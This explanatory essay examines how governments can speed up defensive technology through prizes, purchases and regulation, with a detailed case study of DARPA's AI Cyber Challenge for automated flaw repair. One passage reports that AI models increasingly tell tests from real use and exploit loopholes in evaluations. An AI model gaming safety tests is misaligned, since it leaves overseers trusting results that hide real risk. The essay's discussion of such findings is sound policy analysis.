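# How governments can speed up defensive technology without building it themselves

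## What defensive technology is, and why a government might pay others to build it

Defensive technology is technology that mainly protects people and systems from harm and helps defenders more than attackers. In cybersecurity, one example is software that finds security flaws in other programs and writes fixes for them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a prize contest for such software, the AI Cyber Challenge. In biodefence, an example is a smallpox vaccine that a government stockpiles in case of an outbreak or attack. In AI safety, it might be a monitor that watches an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little human oversight) and stops the agent when it steps outside its instructions. The term excludes weapons, even defensive ones such as missile interceptors.

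A government that wants more of this technology can build it in its own laboratories. It can also give firms, universities and charities a reason to build it, by funding the work, promising to buy the result, offering a prize or passing a rule. This second approach has obvious advantages and some less obvious drawbacks, and it depends on officials being able to recognise defensive technology.

Definitions of defensive technology vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines defensive technologies as those that reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it. Under this definition, checking orders for synthetic DNA counts as a defence against AI-assisted bioweapons because it leaves the AI unchanged, but a safeguard that developers train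 into the AI model does not count. Governments fund both, so a wider definition that includes both is more useful for comparing what they do. Many protective tools are also dual use, meaning they can be used for attack as well as protection. For example, a program that finds a flaw for a system's owner will find the same flaw for an intruder.

### Where the idea comes from

In a 2002 paper on existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A society can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, which Bostrom called differential technological development and discussed again in his book *Superintelligence*. People usually take the idea to mean that society should speed up technologies that reduce risk and hold back those that add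 to it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recasts it as a principle for governing innovation. The paper cites climate policy as a precedent, because advancing low-emission technology shows how changing the relative timing of technologies can curb a harm. The parallel is imperfect because a low-emission power plant replaces a dirtier one, whereas most defensive technology leaves the threat in place and reduces its effects.

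Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, brought a version of this to a much larger audience. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) replied to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted renewed enthusiasm for technology and trusted markets to build it. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but made an exception for a few dangers, above all superintelligent AI. Just over a year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated the programme under its now familiar abbreviation, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Under d/acc, a technology should shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities. Buterin sees these two conditions as linked because democratic and decentralised societies thrive where defence is easy, whereas people who are easy to attack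 live with the danger until somebody strong offers protection and then stays in charge.

Governments are therefore awkward funders for d/acc. Buterin thinks central authorities are often a source of risk, and one of his examples is the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He favours collective funding for open projects that have no natural business model, but he wants to distribute it through mechanisms that no single authority controls.

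The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which argued that if superhuman AI is only a few years away, there is no time to rely on speeding up good technologies alone, and governments must also slow the bad ones. Buterin partly agreed. He proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, controls built into industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He described both as temporary measures that would give people time to build defences.

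Others turned the idea into programmes and project proposals. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First opened a programme for founders of defensive companies, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast interviewed Buterin. In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals that has since grown to ten on science and seven on security. The security projects include automatically rewriting critical open-source code to remove a common class of flaw, detecting new pathogens by mass genetic sequencing, and protecting AI models from theft by foreign states. In January 2026 IFP invited more proposals, offering authors $10,000 for each one it published and help finding philanthropic funding and a project leader.

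The foreword to the collection, IFP's *Preparing for Launch* (2025), shares Bostrom's premise that the order of inventions can matter as much as the inventions themselves. An AI system that can break into computers is less of a threat if a similar system has already found and fixed the vulnerabilities. But IFP thinks the original framing of differential technology development is too narrowly about risk and leaves out the harm caused by delay. It cites an estimate by Jacob Trefethen, who makes grants in global health, that a set of achievable medical technologies that don't yet exist would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. The same market failures hold back both these technologies and defensive ones, so the collection covers both science and security.

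By August 2026 the idea had become mainstream in AI safety research. One goal of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is to steer the balance between offence and defence towards safety, often by developing AI systems that specialise in defence.

### Why firms build too little of it

A firm invests when it expects to earn more than it spends. Defensive technology often doesn't earn enough, even when its value to society is enormous, and the most general reason is that it also benefits people who do not pay for it. Vaccinating one person helps protect their neighbours. Fixing a flaw in a free software library protects every company that uses it, including those that contributed nothing. Bengio and colleagues observe that the benefits of resilience are diffuse, so individual organisations underinvest in it. They add that AI developers bear only some of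 the potential cost of the risks their systems create.

The second reason is that hardly anyone buys protection against a rare catastrophe before one happens. Demand for a drug against an engineered infection may be zero for two decades and then, within a week, exceed what any factory can supply. A firm that waits for this demand will be too late to meet it, so it would have to build early and cover its costs for years without sales.

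Pressure to keep prices down makes this worse. In an emergency, voters and officials will not tolerate a company charging whatever desperate buyers would pay, and a government can push the price down by bargaining hard, imposing price controls or overriding a patent. It is most tempted to do so once the product exists, because by then the developer has spent the money and cannot take it back. Investors expect this, and an official's sincere assurance in a calm year does little to reassure them, since a different official may be in office when an outbreak comes.

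An invented example shows how the three problems combine. Suppose a drug costs $500 million to develop, and there is a 10 per cent chance of an outbreak that calls for it before the patent runs out. Ignoring interest and manufacturing costs, the firm breaks even only if it would earn $5 billion in sales if the outbreak happens. If the drug would then prevent $100 billion of harm, its expected value to society is $10 billion, twenty times the cost of development. But suppose the firm expects the government to limit its emergency revenue to $1 billion. Its expected revenue is then only $100 million, less than the $500 million development cost, so it will reasonably choose to work on something else.

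Firms have made such choices. Richard Moulange, who works on biosecurity and AI, recalls in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then more or less shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Tuberculosis is not a rare emergency, so the example illustrates the effect of patients' ability to pay more than the problem of preparing for crises, but it does show that a firm may set a product aside despite technical success.

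Figures on AI also suggest underinvestment, though only weakly. IFP estimated that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) made up about 2 per cent of published AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, according to Bengio and colleagues. These figures don't prove underinvestment, because nobody knows what the right share would be. Philanthropy is also increasing the funding available. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical solutions for AI resilience.

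The market does provide some defence. Companies spend freely on protecting their own networks, and IFP acknowledges that leading AI developers have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models. The market falls shortest on shared goods and protection against rare events. If a government subsidises security products that companies already buy, it will mostly pay for purchases they would have made anyway. Such a subsidy has little additionality, which is the part of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the government's action.

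### The instruments

A government can close the gap with push funding, which pays for the work whether or not it succeeds, or with pull funding, which pays only for a result. It can also use its position as a customer, regulator or host. These approaches differ most in who bears the loss if the technology never works.

| Instrument | What the government does | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
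| Push funding | Pays for development as it goes along, usually through a grant | Mostly the government, which has spent the money either way |
| Pull funding | Pays only for a result, through a prize or a promised purchase | The developer and its investors |
| Purchase | Signs a contract with a supplier, sometimes before the product exists | The supplier if payment waits for delivery; the government to the extent that it pays in advance |
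| Regulatory reward | Gives a successful developer a legal advantage, such as faster review of a drug | The developer |
| Mandate | Requires firms to adopt a protection | The firms that comply, and their customers; the public if the protection does not work |
| Access and convening | Brings firms and defenders together, and arranges early or cheap use of tools | The participants, who mainly risk staff time |

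Pull funding takes several forms. An inducement prize is a reward that the government announces in advance for whoever meets a stated goal. An advance market commitment is a binding offer, open to any qualifying supplier, to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist or that nobody yet supplies at scale. An advance purchase agreement names the supplier, and the government signs it before the product is approved or ready. Under a first-customer contract, a public body pays a firm to develop a product and becomes the product's first user. These last two fall between pull funding and ordinary purchasing. The best-known regulatory reward is the US priority review voucher, which a company can earn by winning approval for a product. The voucher gives faster review to one application for a different drug, and the company can sell it to another company.

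Governments often combine these methods. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid vaccines, used both market commitments and quicker regulation. The mix affects who takes part. A university team with no capital can live on a grant but cannot finance three years of work in the hope of a prize. A large company can, but it will want a prize big enough to cover the risk.

Bengio and colleagues compile a list from the policy literature that is similar to this table. Their "positive" incentives are advance market commitments, tax credits, public procurement and lower regulatory hurdles. They also mention competitions, and suggest that agencies could convene AI companies and encourage them to give defenders early, discounted access to models. A tax credit works much like a grant, except that the firm chooses the project and must have money to spend first.

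Their "negative" incentives, liability and insurance, are less direct. Liability makes harm expensive, and an insurer that has to pay for the harm may charge less to clients who protect themselves. Demand for protection can then grow without officials choosing which products firms should build. Buterin suggests extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks in the course of causing a catastrophe, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a reason to improve their security. As with most liability for catastrophes, the difficulty is that a firm takes too little care if it knows the damages would bankrupt it before it could pay them in full.

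### Buying or building

The first reason for a government to pay others to build defensive technology is that they know things it doesn't. Somebody who maintains hospital software knows which repairs would break the system, and a vaccine manufacturer knows which production step fails at scale. A ministry can slowly learn some of this, but not all of it for every field. A prize or an open purchase offer lets people with this knowledge come forward without the ministry having to find them.

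Paying others to build defensive technology also lets several teams compete with different designs, and those with weak designs lose customers or prizes. Moulange argues that businesses are better than governments and academic funders at getting a tool to its users, because customers start paying only when the tool is worth something to them. He complains that researchers in AI and biology instead announce that a model will speed up vaccine development, release the code with poor documentation, and never ask whether vaccine developers wanted it. In AI, the talent, computers and most capable models are also mostly outside government. A government that wanted to build everything itself would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world while offering civil-service pay.

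The classic treatment of the opposite case is *The Proper Scope of Government*, by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997), which examines when a government should provide a service in-house and when it should contract out. In their model, whoever provides the service can invest in improving its quality or reducing its cost, and contracts cannot specify everything about quality that matters. Under those conditions, a private contractor has a stronger incentive than a government employee both to improve quality and to cut costs. The incentive to cut costs is typically too strong, because the contractor ignores the damage to qualities the contract leaves out. The paper applies the model to private prisons.

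Suppose a contractor on a fixed price can save $10 million by making a change that costs $4 million. The change also lowers quality in ways the contract does not mention, and the public loses $8 million worth of value as a result. The contractor makes the change and gains $6 million, while society loses $2 million overall. A salaried official who keeps none of the saving would not bother to make the change. But the official also would not bother with a harmless change that had the same saving and cost, and society would then miss out on a gain of $6 million.

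One remedy is to let the contractor keep only part of any saving. *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible* extends the model to allow such cost-sharing. With a 30 per cent share, the contractor in the example would gain only $3 million from the quality-reducing change, which costs $4 million, so it would not make the change. It would also forgo the saving that does not harm quality. In the extended model, private managers can also run up extra costs for their own benefit, while public managers have less opportunity to do so. Reimbursing costs makes this waste cheaper for the firm, which is a drawback of cost-sharing.

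How far this counts against buying defensive technology depends on what a contract can measure. Vaccines are fairly easy because a contract can name the number of doses, the delivery date and the regulator that must approve the product. Security software is harder because a buyer can plant flaws in a program and count how many the software repairs, but cannot list the flaws that nobody has found yet. AI safety is harder still. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for measuring the risks of AI systems as being at an early stage, and report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A contractor whose payment depends on a model passing a safety test may therefore deliver a model that passes but is little safer. By Hart and colleagues' reasoning, the case for contracting out is weakest in AI safety, even though outside talent makes it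 most attractive there.

Secrecy is another reason to build in-house. Some defences lose their value if attackers learn how they work, and others require knowledge of the weapon they are meant to stop. Moulange accepts that part of biodefence stays within national security agencies for good reasons, and that developers doing such work cannot use prices to judge whether it is useful. He suggests instead confirming in advance that the intended users want the tool, giving them prototypes early, and measuring how much it helps them.

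Sometimes there is also only one credible supplier, or none. A single supplier faces no competing bids to keep its price down, and if there is none, the government must either build the technology itself or first pay someone to develop the ability. A government that buys technology also still needs its own experts to write the specification and judge what arrives. Proposals that IFP published in 2026 reflect this. For technology that lets outsiders check what others are doing with AI hardware, IFP recommends prizes, shared hardware for testing, and research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It also asks Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that would lead the prize competitions.

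### Can officials tell which technologies favour defence?

All of these instruments depend on officials knowing which technologies are defensive, often before the technologies exist. Officials may not be able to judge this, and if they subsidise the wrong technology, they spend public money helping attackers.

In biology, it can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Moulange summarises work by the research organisation RAND that finds five asymmetries between attack and defence, four of them in the attacker's favour. Pathogens copy themselves and spread, while vaccines have to be made in factories. A vial of something lethal costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker needs only one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, but defenders must prepare for all of them. An attacker can also keep trying, whereas missing a single pandemic is a disaster for defenders.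 The defenders' one advantage is that they have more money and can mostly work in the open. Moulange argues that, given these asymmetries, a tool that helps both sides equally still changes the balance between them. His example is AI for designing proteins, which can improve a vaccine about as easily as a pathogen. An official could reasonably class protein design as medical research, and therefore as defensive, but might be wrong.

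Forecasting is no more reliable. IFP recalls that in 1955 John von Neumann foresaw the spread of automation and the danger of climate change, but in the same period also expected cheap nuclear energy everywhere. The processors that now train AI models were developed from video game hardware. Rules written for today's technology also become outdated quickly. Buterin notes that a Californian AI bill set its threshold at a training cost of $100 million, shortly before the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million.

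One reply is that the difficulty varies by technology, and some technologies have little conceivable use in an attack. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects against both natural and engineered viruses. Moulange also includes microbial forensics, which can show whether a pathogen was engineered and which laboratory it came from, because it deters attackers who fear being traced. He says such tools give no offensive advantage. That may be slightly too strong, since an attacker could use the same tools to check whether a pathogen would be traced to him, but the advantage to the defender still looks much larger. Officials who support only clear cases like these will make fewer mistakes, but they will leave out general-purpose tools.

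In doubtful cases, funders can at least work through a set of questions that Jason Matheny, a former director of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, drew up for use before a project begins. As Moulange reports them, the first two are how long a major rival state would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how long a terrorist group with the resources of al-Qaeda in the 2000s would need. The answers are guesses, but writing them down forces a programme manager to think about the attacker and leaves a record that others can dispute.

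Another reply is to take the choice away from officials. A prize can name the protection wanted and leave the method to the entrants, though someone must still choose the goal and set the reward. People are bad at valuing such things in the abstract. Buterin cites a survey in which respondents offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Under his own proposal, deep funding, jurors answer only comparative questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their answers across thousands of projects. He acknowledges that earlier schemes of this kind turned into popularity contests or favoured people with friends among the judges. Such schemes also don't resolve the objection, because a jury can judge which project was more useful without knowing whether it was more useful to attackers.

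IFP would vary the strategy by field. It thinks accelerating defence may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can deploy a new capability about as fast as attackers. In parts of biology, it would also restrict access to dangerous capabilities, because vaccines and air-cleaning equipment spread slowly compared with the worst pandemics. IFP also recommends closely tracking what the newest AI models can do, which would give governments advance warning to prepare and keep them from acting too soon. For instance, proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be prohibitively expensive today but might become cheap as AI coding improves. A government might therefore do better to fix its slow software procurement now and pay for the proofs later.

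That approach depends on early information from AI developers and evidence about which defences work, and governments do not yet have enough of either. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most resilience measures against AI risks are. Moulange would like randomised trials that give a new tool to some expert defenders but not others, and then compare their work. Researchers already run similar trials to measure how much AI helps novices with laboratory biology.

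## A prize for software that repairs security flaws: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025, and its entrants built cyber reasoning systems, which had to find and repair flaws without human help. The contest dealt with open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and build on. Hospitals, power plants and banks depend on it, and volunteers maintain much of it. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) illustrates the danger with a 2024 case in which a contributor using the name Jia Tan tried to hide a back door in XZ Utils, a small tool included in several versions of Linux.

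DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. In it, automated systems found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs on a purpose-built computer platform. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the AI Cyber Challenge winner's account of its system, describes the earlier contest as a proof of concept. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software and added large language models, AI that reads and writes text and code.

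### From 42 entries to one scored round

Forty-two teams entered through an open track or a small-business track, which also required a technical paper. At the semifinal in August 2024, the organisers cut the field to seven teams. The teams' systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. One system also found a real bug in SQLite3, a database engine that runs on billions of devices.

The organisers narrowed the task over time. A competitor, lkmidas (2025), recalls that they first wanted systems that could handle many programming languages. By the semifinal, the contest covered only C programs, Java programs and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and the final dropped the kernel.

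The semifinal also exposed two design mistakes, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of the contest. A patch counted only if the same system had proved that the flaw existed, which penalised systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery. Teams also had to do a lot of engineering to adapt their systems to each new project. For the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all teams and adopted the common format of OSS-Fuzz. This Google service tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. The study is very well informed but not independent. Its authors had access to the contest database and the finalists' code, and they include members of three competing teams and of Kudu Dynamics, the firm that organised the contest for DARPA.

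The final began with three unscored practice rounds. The single scored round started around 2 July 2025 (Trail of Bits, *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!*, 2025) and lasted about 143 hours. Teams could not intervene after installing their systems on cloud servers. The systems had no internet access except to approved AI models and whatever they needed to build their own software.

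The organisers copied real projects and added flaws to the copies, so that no planted flaw reached the public code. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, because an AI model might have memorised the repair for a published flaw during training. The scored part of the final had 48 challenges from 24 projects, including Wireshark, which inspects network traffic, and XZ. In 16 challenges, the system had 12 hours to search the whole program. In the other 32, it had six hours to check a recent change to the code, much as a maintainer would before accepting a contribution. Eight of these 32 contained no planted flaw and were included only to test whether the systems would find real ones.

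A system could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | Points | What the system had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working |
| Alert assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A correct judgement on whether another tool's warning is genuine |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A correct link between the proof, patch or alert that concern the same flaw |

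The points for a proof, patch or assessment fell over time, reaching half their initial value at the deadline. A system earned 2 points for proving a flaw immediately and 6 more for repairing it immediately, before any bonus for linking the two. DARPA (2025) described this as giving repair three times the weight of discovery. A valid patch had to stop the crash and preserve the program's functions, because otherwise deleting the faulty feature would have counted as a repair. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers also checked the submitted patches by hand after the round.

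Wrong answers reduced a team's score through a multiplier. Zhang and colleagues report that a system lost 6 per cent if half its submissions on a challenge were correct, and 13 per cent if 40 per cent were. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. At r = 0.9 the deduction is only 0.01 per cent, so teams could experiment with little risk to their scores.

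### Prizes, credits and the duty to publish

The winner of the final received $4 million, the runner-up $3 million and the third team $1.5 million. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), puts the total prize money at $30.5 million, so more than $20 million was for earlier stages. That made it easier for teams without capital to take part, and three of the seven finalists were academic teams. DARPA's partner was the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US agency that funds medical research.

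AI companies also contributed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. Together these donations came to $1.05 million, about 3 per cent of the prize pot. Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal. Its staff advised the organisers, and so did the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation. In the scored round, each team could spend up to $50,000 on AI models and $85,000 on cloud computing.

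In return for a place in the final, the seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the announcement, and DARPA scheduled the other three releases for later that month. Without this condition, DARPA might have paid for seven proprietary products that the volunteers who maintain open-source code could not afford.

### What the systems found and repaired

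Together the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Published percentages differ because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63. Programme manager Carney's original slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* and DARPA's podcast both use 70. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected figures.

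| | Semifinal | Final, first count | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68 per cent of the 63 planted and 80 per cent of the 54 that their systems found. DARPA's corrected article mistakenly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws found. In the semifinal, teams patched 68 per cent of the flaws they found, so most of the improvement between the two rounds came from finding more flaws. The comparison is loose because the semifinal used only five projects, and the rules and budgets changed afterwards.

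The totals also overstate what any single system found, because they count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. The winner submitted 43 valid proofs and, based on the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report, about 31 valid patches, including those for real flaws. Somebody who installs one system should expect results closer to the winner's.

The machines took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, down from two hours at the semifinal. That doesn't include the time maintainers take to review the patch or users take to install it, which can be far longer for hospital equipment.

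The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025 DARPA reported 18 of these, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, with 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the contest database, count 25 real flaws and 12 patched. Woeste reports 27 candidates, all of which engineers reproduced. Not all of them mattered for security. Most of the Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues list are crashes caused by running out of memory or nesting function calls too deeply. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so they do not regard such a crash as a vulnerability. Maintainers had also fixed some of the other flaws before the engineers got to them, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one.

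### What a repair cost

The most quoted number from the contest is $152. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* called it the price per fix, but Carney's slides define it as the cost per successful task, where a task can be a proof, a patch, an alert assessment or a bundle. The figure covers only cloud computing and AI models. Judging whether an alert is genuine takes much less work than writing a repair, so an average over all four kinds of task is a poor guide to what a repair costs.

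The figure is also hard to reproduce. The seven teams spent $359,000 in the scored round, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 distinct submissions, including incorrect ones, which works out to roughly $600 each. Duplicates may explain the difference, since one malfunctioning system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. If so, the figure is low partly because DARPA counted the same success many times.

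A simpler calculation is to divide the $359,000 by the number of flaws patched. By DARPA's count, the systems patched 54 flaws, 43 planted and 11 real (coincidentally, they also found 54 planted flaws). That is about $6,600 per patched flaw, although the same money also paid for proofs and assessments. Dividing the $30.5 million prize pot by the same 54 patches gives about $565,000. The full programme cost even more, because the prize pot excludes DARPA's staff, the organisers' engineering and whatever the teams spent beyond their winnings.

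DARPA was paying for systems that people could use again, rather than for the contest's 54 patches, 43 of which repaired flaws that the organisers had planted. Suppose a professional would charge $5,000 to find and repair such a flaw. The prize pot would then have bought 6,100 repairs directly. Ignoring running costs, the contest is better value if it leads to more than 6,100 repairs that would not otherwise have happened, or to fewer if they come early enough to prevent expensive attacks. The $5,000 is invented, and DARPA says only that rewards for reporting a bug range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the calculation shows that the contest's value depends almost entirely on what happened after it.

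### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, came second with 219.4, and Theori, a US and South Korean team, came third with 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability rather than better AI. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring through the whole round, while its nearest rivals stalled partway. Wireshark probably caused the stalls, because its test programs needed about a terabyte of disk space and could crash a system that managed its disks badly. The last-placed system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on the one machine that coordinated the others and never recovered. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code.

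Accuracy decided second place, as Trail of Bits (2025) had guessed before the data came out. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before deductions, but it lost 16.3 points because only 32 per cent of its patches were correct. The deduction still looks lenient, at only 7 per cent of Theori's score. Zhang and colleagues trace the errors mainly to bursts of wrong patches on a few challenges, but a volunteer who received such a burst might well stop reading the sender's reports.

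Team Atlanta's design also helped it win. It ran several independent methods for finding flaws and eight AI agents for writing patches, and stopped when any agent produced a patch that passed the checks. This approach was expensive. Team Atlanta spent $103,300 on computing and models, or about $263 per point, while Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and Theori spent $31,800, or about $151 per point for Theori. Variety alone also did not guarantee success. Shellphish, an academic team, built the widest range of techniques, with 53 components, but finished fifth because its system as a whole was unreliable.

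AI did widen the range of flaws the systems could find. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same challenges, it missed 22 flaws that the contest systems had proved. Random inputs rarely get past a check for a valid PDF file or compressed message, whereas a language model can read the code, work out what the check requires and write an input to match. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the system a recent code change, which indicated where to look.

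### What the scores left out

The biggest omission is whether a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws to two AI agents under laboratory conditions and reviewed by hand the patches that passed every automatic check. Of these, 20 of the 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool, were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from an agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. Some patches limited how often a loop could run instead of repairing the error that made it endless. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The organisers' manual review caught such mistakes in the contest, but a user who runs one of these systems outside it has only the automatic checks.

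A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the part of the software under test. The organisers supplied one for every scored challenge and excluded the five challenges without harnesses from the scoring. Many real projects have none, so a maintainer would have to write them first. The contest's generous budgets also gave teams little reason to build systems that run on a single cheap machine, or to use open-source AI models, which cost less and do not tie a volunteer project to a commercial supplier. Two teams adapted such models, and only one used them in the final.

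Zhang and colleagues also regret that the organisers recorded data mainly to monitor and score the systems, so it is often impossible to tell why one failed. They suggest that future organisers enter a simple system of their own as a baseline.

### After the final

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million to help the teams integrate their tools into software relevant to critical infrastructure. Carney told reporters that the agencies would pay it in instalments if the teams showed measurable adoption by important infrastructure organisations. This corrects a weakness of the original prize, which rewarded test performance whether or not anyone later used the system.

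OpenSSF set up a special interest group for the systems and now hosts two projects from the contest, OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain. OSS-CRS is a shared framework that should let users combine the best parts of different systems, according to OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 4* (2026). Team Atlanta used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers have fixed nine. FuzzingBrain comes from the team that finished fourth. Its developers have since reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, the most of any team in Woeste's account, and maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. The 42-b3yond-6ug team reported 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other programs.

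These repairs fixed real flaws in software that people use, so they are better evidence than repairs of planted flaws. But there are still few of them relative to the cost. Woeste gives numbers for only two teams, which together fixed 45 flaws, and nobody has published how serious those flaws were. All the adoption she describes is among toolmakers and open-source projects. She names no hospital or utility that uses a system from the contest, although DARPA and ARPA-H most wanted to protect those organisations.

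One obstacle is the price of running the finalists' systems, which used large cloud clusters at hundreds of dollars per challenge. A volunteer may have a laptop and no budget. Zhang and colleagues expect that projects will also need time to arrange access to AI models and to agree on how to pass a machine's findings to a human reviewer.

The other obstacle is the reviewer's time. Maintainers already receive many worthless bug reports, and a system that produces reports in minutes can easily make this worse. After the final, OpenSSF brought in OSTIF, which had the security firm Ada Logics reproduce every candidate flaw before anyone contacted a maintainer. Several reports came with a patch. The process worked, but it relied on paid experts to check 27 findings over several rounds. Woeste suggests that the systems first read a project's documentation and discard findings that its maintainers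 do not regard as security problems. This would have removed the Apache POI crashes, for example, but somebody would still have to decide whether a plausible patch is correct.

### What the prize sped up

It is difficult to judge how much the competition added, because general-purpose AI improved so quickly. The finalists relied on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which their makers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues point to striking results in finding and repairing flaws in early 2026, including those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of this progress would probably have happened without DARPA, because AI companies had commercial reasons to make their models better at programming, and models that are good at writing code are usually better at finding mistakes in it.

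The laboratory test with Claude Code gives a rough idea of how much the specialised systems added. The general-purpose tool correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted flaws, compared with 43 for all seven contest systems together. The comparison favours Claude Code because it did not have to find the flaws or run unattended for six days, but nobody had spent two years preparing it for the contest. The contest systems repaired 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent could, and failed on nine that at least one of the agents repaired. The top-ranked system, Team Atlanta's, also had a lower error rate, with 16 per cent of its patches wrong, compared with 38 per cent of the Claude Code patches that passed the automatic checks.

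Zhang and colleagues argue that the contest and the newer models complement each other. Language models still produce false information and give different answers to the same question, so it helps to combine them with conventional tools that run the program and check the result, and the teams found many ways to do this. The argument is reasonable, but they also concede that stronger models will allow simpler systems, and some of the more elaborate parts of the 2025 systems may already be unnecessary.

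The prize therefore probably did little to speed up AI's ability to find flaws. It more likely sped up the parts that AI companies had less reason to provide: free published code for a complete system, a shared framework, methods for testing patches, and a working way to get flaws found by machines to volunteers who can act on them. There is no firm evidence of how much time the contest saved even on these. A baseline system in both the semifinal and the final, built each time from the best general model then on sale, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the models alone. At less than $140,000 in computing and model credits per entry, it would have been a minor expense in a contest with $30.5 million in prizes.

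### Publishing a tool that attackers can use

Cyber reasoning systems can help attackers as well as defenders, and DARPA required the teams to publish theirs, which made them available to everyone, including criminals and hostile states. Attackers can also ignore the half of the system that writes patches, which takes more care to get right than the other half.

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for the organising firm, accept that people could adapt the systems to generate attacks automatically. They add that attackers could misuse contest data, especially proofs of real flaws that nobody has repaired yet. They reply that the systems repair flaws as well as find them, and that defenders gain if they can find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. OSS-Fuzz is based on the same reasoning. The organisers report unrepaired flaws privately to maintainers and withhold the details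 until a repair is out or 90 days have passed. Carney's timetable also delayed the release of the contest data until after disclosure to maintainers.

The scoring rules partly support this reply. The contest gave no points for turning a crash into a working break-in, which often takes much more work, and it gave three times as many points for repairing a flaw as for proving that one existed. Teams therefore had reason to focus on the work that helps defenders most. An agency that funds flaw-finding research through ordinary grants has less control over whether researchers concentrate on finding flaws or repairing them.

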